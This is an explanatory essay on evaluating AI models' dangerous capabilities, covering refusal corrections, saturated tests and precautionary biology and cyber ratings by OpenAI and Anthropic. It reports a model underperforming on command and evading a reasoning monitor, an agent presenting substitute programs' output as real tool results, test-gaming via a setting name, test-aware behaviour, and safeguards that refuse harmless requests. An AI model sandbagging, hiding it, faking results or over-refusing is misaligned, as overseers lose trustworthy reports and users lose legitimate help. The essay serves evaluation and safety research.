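Their conclusion weakens claims about misuse less, because the evaluator only has to get more out of the model than an attacker could. Evaluators often have a version without safety training and can train it further. They lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it. A failure is therefore better evidence about what amateurs could do than about what a government with its own experts could.

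Refusals are easier to detect, but correcting for them takes some judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's results on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, for which OpenAI had set a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63%), but it refused or only partly answered many questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%, which passed the threshold.

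The increase is equivalent to 16 questions. In its own tests of Astra, SecureBio instead left out refused questions, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. If Astra had guessed at all 16 refused questions, it would have got about four right and scored 70%, still below the threshold. The best check is to run a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did for some of its harder biology tests.

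Deliberate underperformance is the hardest explanation to exclude. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, the weapons-knowledge benchmark, and its accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when told to, but not that it does so unprompted.

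Further training on the task may recover a hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work where people can supply correct examples, but not for abilities beyond what humans know how to do. Evaluators can also compare the result with the model's scores on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the model does badly only when the subject is dangerous, the failure needs an explanation other than inability.

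A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it has no plan to mislead. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, 500 times on each of the 55 harmful requests that most often led it to remark that someone might be testing it. The model refused in 80% of the runs where it said it suspected the user was testing its safety, and in 35% of those where it voiced no suspicion of a test.

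Some requests might provoke both suspicion and refusal, which would produce a gap even if suspicion had no effect on refusal. But the gap remained large, 74% against 39%, when Zhuang and Aranguri weighted every request equally. The result is still a correlation in one model, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that refuses in a test will refuse in ordinary use.

Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested isn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so, according to an Anthropic report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

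Faults in the task are more ordinary. OpenAI found that one of its older research tests included problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that can browse the web and run code, apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. According to OpenAI, the agent began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches, and it scored lower on those questions than an older model.

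Having a person attempt the task with the same materials will expose many faults in a test. A score below chance can also be a sign of a fault. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. Picking one at random would succeed 20% of the time, but Astra scored 0%. The task did not specify how many of the five were right, so Astra may have failed by choosing the wrong number of proteins, which would be little evidence about its knowledge of biology.

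If none of these explanations fits, the evaluator can conclude that the model couldn't do this task with this much help, and that people with fewer resources probably couldn't get it to do the task either.

### Explaining a success

A success shows that the model did what the test rewarded, which may differ from what the evaluator wanted to measure. The protein test had this problem too. Some earlier versions of Astra used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many proteins were right, and OpenAI retired the test.

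A model may also succeed by recalling memorised answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The flaws were public, so Astra might have seen solutions in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw and used that instead.

New questions can check whether a model's score came from memory. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second set of 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Memory can't explain these results, though it may have inflated Astra's score on the first set.

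The model may also have had an easier target than the claim requires. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. The first result alone would have supported a much weaker claim.

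A success by an unplanned route can still be relevant. If a model gets into a system through a flaw the designers didn't have in mind, it hasn't shown the intended skill, but the access would be just as useful to an attacker. A clue in the name of a test setting, however, wouldn't be available in a real attack. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the same route would exist outside the test.

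A model can also fake its results. When ChatGPT agent could not install a protein-design tool in one of SecureBio's tests, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results. Someone therefore has to examine both the model's output and its account of how it produced it.

### The look-up table

A system can get a perfect score on a test without having any general ability. For example, a system that is only a table of every test question and its correct answer would get full marks but couldn't answer any other question.

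Nobody thinks current models are look-up tables, but the argument shows that a score supports a conclusion about other questions only with further assumptions. People who disagree about those assumptions can draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

An evaluator can repair the inference by defending three assumptions. The first is that the model could not have stored the answers. If a question has ten blanks and each can take any of 100 values, it has 100^10, or 10^20, versions. A table of a trillion answers would cover one version in 100 million, so a model that correctly answers several versions chosen at random is almost certainly working them out.

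The second assumption is that the test questions are a fair sample of the tasks the evaluator cares about. Barnett and Thiergart accept the prediction that a model that correctly answers 60% of a random sample from a large pool of questions will get about 60% of the rest right. But they point out that real tasks don't come from a standard pool.

The evaluator therefore also has to assume that whatever allows the model to pass the test would help it with the hazardous task. New questions can't establish this, so the evaluator needs the evidence of construct validity described earlier.

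The same argument applies to failures. A capable model could recognise every test question and pass it to a part of itself that answers wrongly. New questions don't rule this out, because the model might recognise them just as easily. The evaluator would have to show that the model can't tell the test from ordinary use, or find evidence of the ability in the model's internal workings.

### What a success means for danger

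Even a well-supported success shows only that a model has a skill, and whether that skill is dangerous depends on who uses it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that a capability is dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. It compares an actor's existing money, skills and equipment to the rungs of a ladder. AI adds some rungs, and the question is how many are still missing.

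CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A novice without a laboratory would still face several other obstacles, but for a well-equipped group whose staff could already follow such a protocol, not having one might have been the only obstacle.

### When every new model passes

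A test is passed out, or "saturated" as evaluators usually say, when nearly every new model passes it. In the earlier invented example, capable models passed the proxy task 95% of the time and incapable ones 40% of the time, so a pass raised the probability that a model was capable from 20% to 37%.

Suppose that newer models know more, and incapable ones now pass 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 190 of the 200 capable ones and 720 of the 800 incapable ones would pass. Only 190 of those 910, or 21%, are capable. A pass is then almost uninformative, because 20% of the models were capable to begin with, and models rarely fail, which is the result that would help clear them.

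When all the new models pass a test, the developer can no longer use it to rule out danger, but the passes don't prove that the models are dangerous. The developer also can't tell from the test whether all the new models have become dangerous or the test was always too easy, because both would produce the same results.

*Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model reached the top of many of the company's tests. It also says Anthropic's new policy puts less emphasis on scores that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. That is a reasonable response to uninformative scores, but an overall judgement is harder for an outsider to check than a number.

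OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could help a novice with laboratory work. After the correction for refusals, Astra scored above the threshold on three, and OpenAI thinks two of those may be passed out. On the fourth, Astra scored 45% against a threshold of 54%, even with every refusal counted as correct. But that test has the weakness Epoch AI found in LAB-Bench, which is that an attacker could often look up the correct protocol. OpenAI rated Astra "High" for biology as a precaution.

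When models pass a test, it has to be replaced with one they still fail. For its higher "Critical" level, which concerns helping experts develop new threats, OpenAI introduced three tests in which the model predicts the unpublished results of experiments scientists had already run. The model can't have memorised the results, and nobody has to do new laboratory work. One of the experiments used viruses that infect only bacteria.

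Astra fell below the threshold on all three new tests and on an older one. On the new tests, a version trained not to refuse scored about the same, so refusals don't explain the failure. The thresholds are less certain, because OpenAI says it found them difficult to set, based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to revise them.

A passed-out test can still help find faults. If earlier models passed it easily and a stronger one fails, the likely cause is a refusal or a problem with the setup. The 60 laboratory questions exposed such a fault in the testing of Astra, whose raw score would otherwise have looked like a loss of ability.

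### Precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 precautions, which include stricter blocking of weapons-related requests and better protection against theft. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the stricter level unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, as it had for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

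Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model lists the evidence, including expert red teaming, virology questions, biological design tests and a trial of whether the model helps people plan how to acquire biological weapons. In the trial, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

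Groups that small can reliably detect only large differences, and nobody carried out a plan. Anthropic later explained that, because scores were rising, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education.

Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology questions. It got the highest score on repairing laboratory protocols but stayed below the expert baselines. It did better on questions that required finding and combining obscure publications, answering four out of ten, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

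Seven outside experts saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could make a semi-experienced person lose months of work. In the review *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch, a critic of AI companies' safety claims, observed that the system performed much like past models on OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI answered that small improvements add up. If four updates each raise a score by three points and the margin of error is five, no single comparison shows a clear improvement, but the last model is 12 points ahead of the first. Comparing each model only with the one before it can therefore hide a large change. The argument doesn't show where the danger begins, so OpenAI still had to judge that this system was close enough to that point. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same rating, with the same explanation.

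### From "cannot rule out" to a Critical rating

OpenAI's decision about Astra's hacking ability started the same way but ended with much more direct evidence. Under the company's policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

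OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule this out, citing strong preliminary test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

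On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. By then it had the results from the newer set of flaws and from the browser, and Astra had also gained full control of a well-defended operating system. Irregular's tests on real software and hardware also supported this conclusion. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This evidence mostly fits the definition. OpenAI's experts described successes against one browser and one operating system, but the definition requires "many" systems. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could say that the published results fall slightly short of the threshold. Still, waiting for successes against more systems would have had little value, since the safeguards would be the same.

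Astra's working attacks were themselves a hazard because they relied on flaws that had not been fixed on other people's computers. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the product names.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

In 2026 Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

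In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5, partly because it judged the model no riskier than Mythos 5. On 1 September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1, the version it released more widely.

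Having two thresholds lets a developer act on the nearer danger without claiming that the more distant one has arrived. But it also means that if the argument relies heavily on a comparison with an earlier model, any mistake about that model carries over to its successors.

The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more specific but also seems harder to meet, and a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might have come closer to meeting the old version.

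### The dispute over precaution

Critics can object that precautionary ratings are unfalsifiable. If a pass counts as a sign of danger, and a failure might mean that the model refused or deceived the testers, then no result would ever clear a model, and anyone could say "we cannot rule it out" about any system.

The decisions so far don't quite fit this description. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI found that Astra was not Critical for biology and not High for improving AI systems. But the objection is reasonable when a developer doesn't say what would change its mind, or rewrites a threshold as models approach it. Outsiders can't easily check the safeguards either. *ChatGPT Agent* says they basically couldn't disprove a claim to have met OpenAI's security standard.

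The other objection is that safeguards can hinder legitimate use. Anthropic admitted that those on Fable 5 were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to computer security.

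OpenAI's biology results allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, unsafe answers to the most severe test prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. If one biology request in 10,000 is severe, the change would prevent 0.055 unsafe answers and cause about 110 extra refusals per 10,000 requests, or about 2,000 extra refusals for each unsafe answer prevented.

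The change would be worth it if one unsafe answer did more harm than 2,000 unnecessary refusals. That seems likely if the answer brings someone much closer to a weapon, but not if it repeats information from a textbook. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and test prompts are not typical requests. Still, the calculation suggests that developers can prevent more unnecessary refusals by making safeguards precise than by demanding proof before using any.

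Supporters of precaution reply that the two possible mistakes are not equally serious, as in the earlier cost-ratio calculation. One OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although he could not say for sure that it was dangerous. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the rating as an example for other developers.

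The mistakes also differ in how easily a developer can undo them. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the stricter protections from Claude Opus 4 if it later found the model below the threshold, but nobody can take back instructions that an attacker has copied. This difference is a strong argument for temporary precautions, but it doesn't justify keeping them after good evidence arrives.

### Results that should lower a rating

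A precautionary rating is falsifiable if the developer states in advance which results would lower it. OpenAI has said that further laboratory uplift studies might change its biology rating for Astra. It would be better to name the result. For instance, OpenAI could commit to lowering the rating if a registered trial with a current model rules out an increase of more than a stated amount in novices' success.

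A developer should also lower a rating if the evidence for it turns out to be wrong. If Astra's hacking scores had fallen sharply on the newer flaws, memorisation would have explained the perfect score on the older ones, and OpenAI would have had less reason for concern. Repeated failure on a step that no attacker could avoid would also justify a lower rating, provided that the evaluators used a version of the model that doesn't refuse and looked hard for other explanations for the failure.

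A new model can also warrant a lower rating than related models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, though it stated some uncertainty. The company described Sonnet 5 as less advanced than its larger models.

Neither better safeguards nor a year without an attack should lower a capability rating. Safeguards reduce the residual risk, but the model still has the capability if someone steals it. A year without an attack is weak evidence. If a model doubled the annual chance of an attack from 1% to 2%, a year without one would still be 98% likely, compared with 99% if the model had made no difference.
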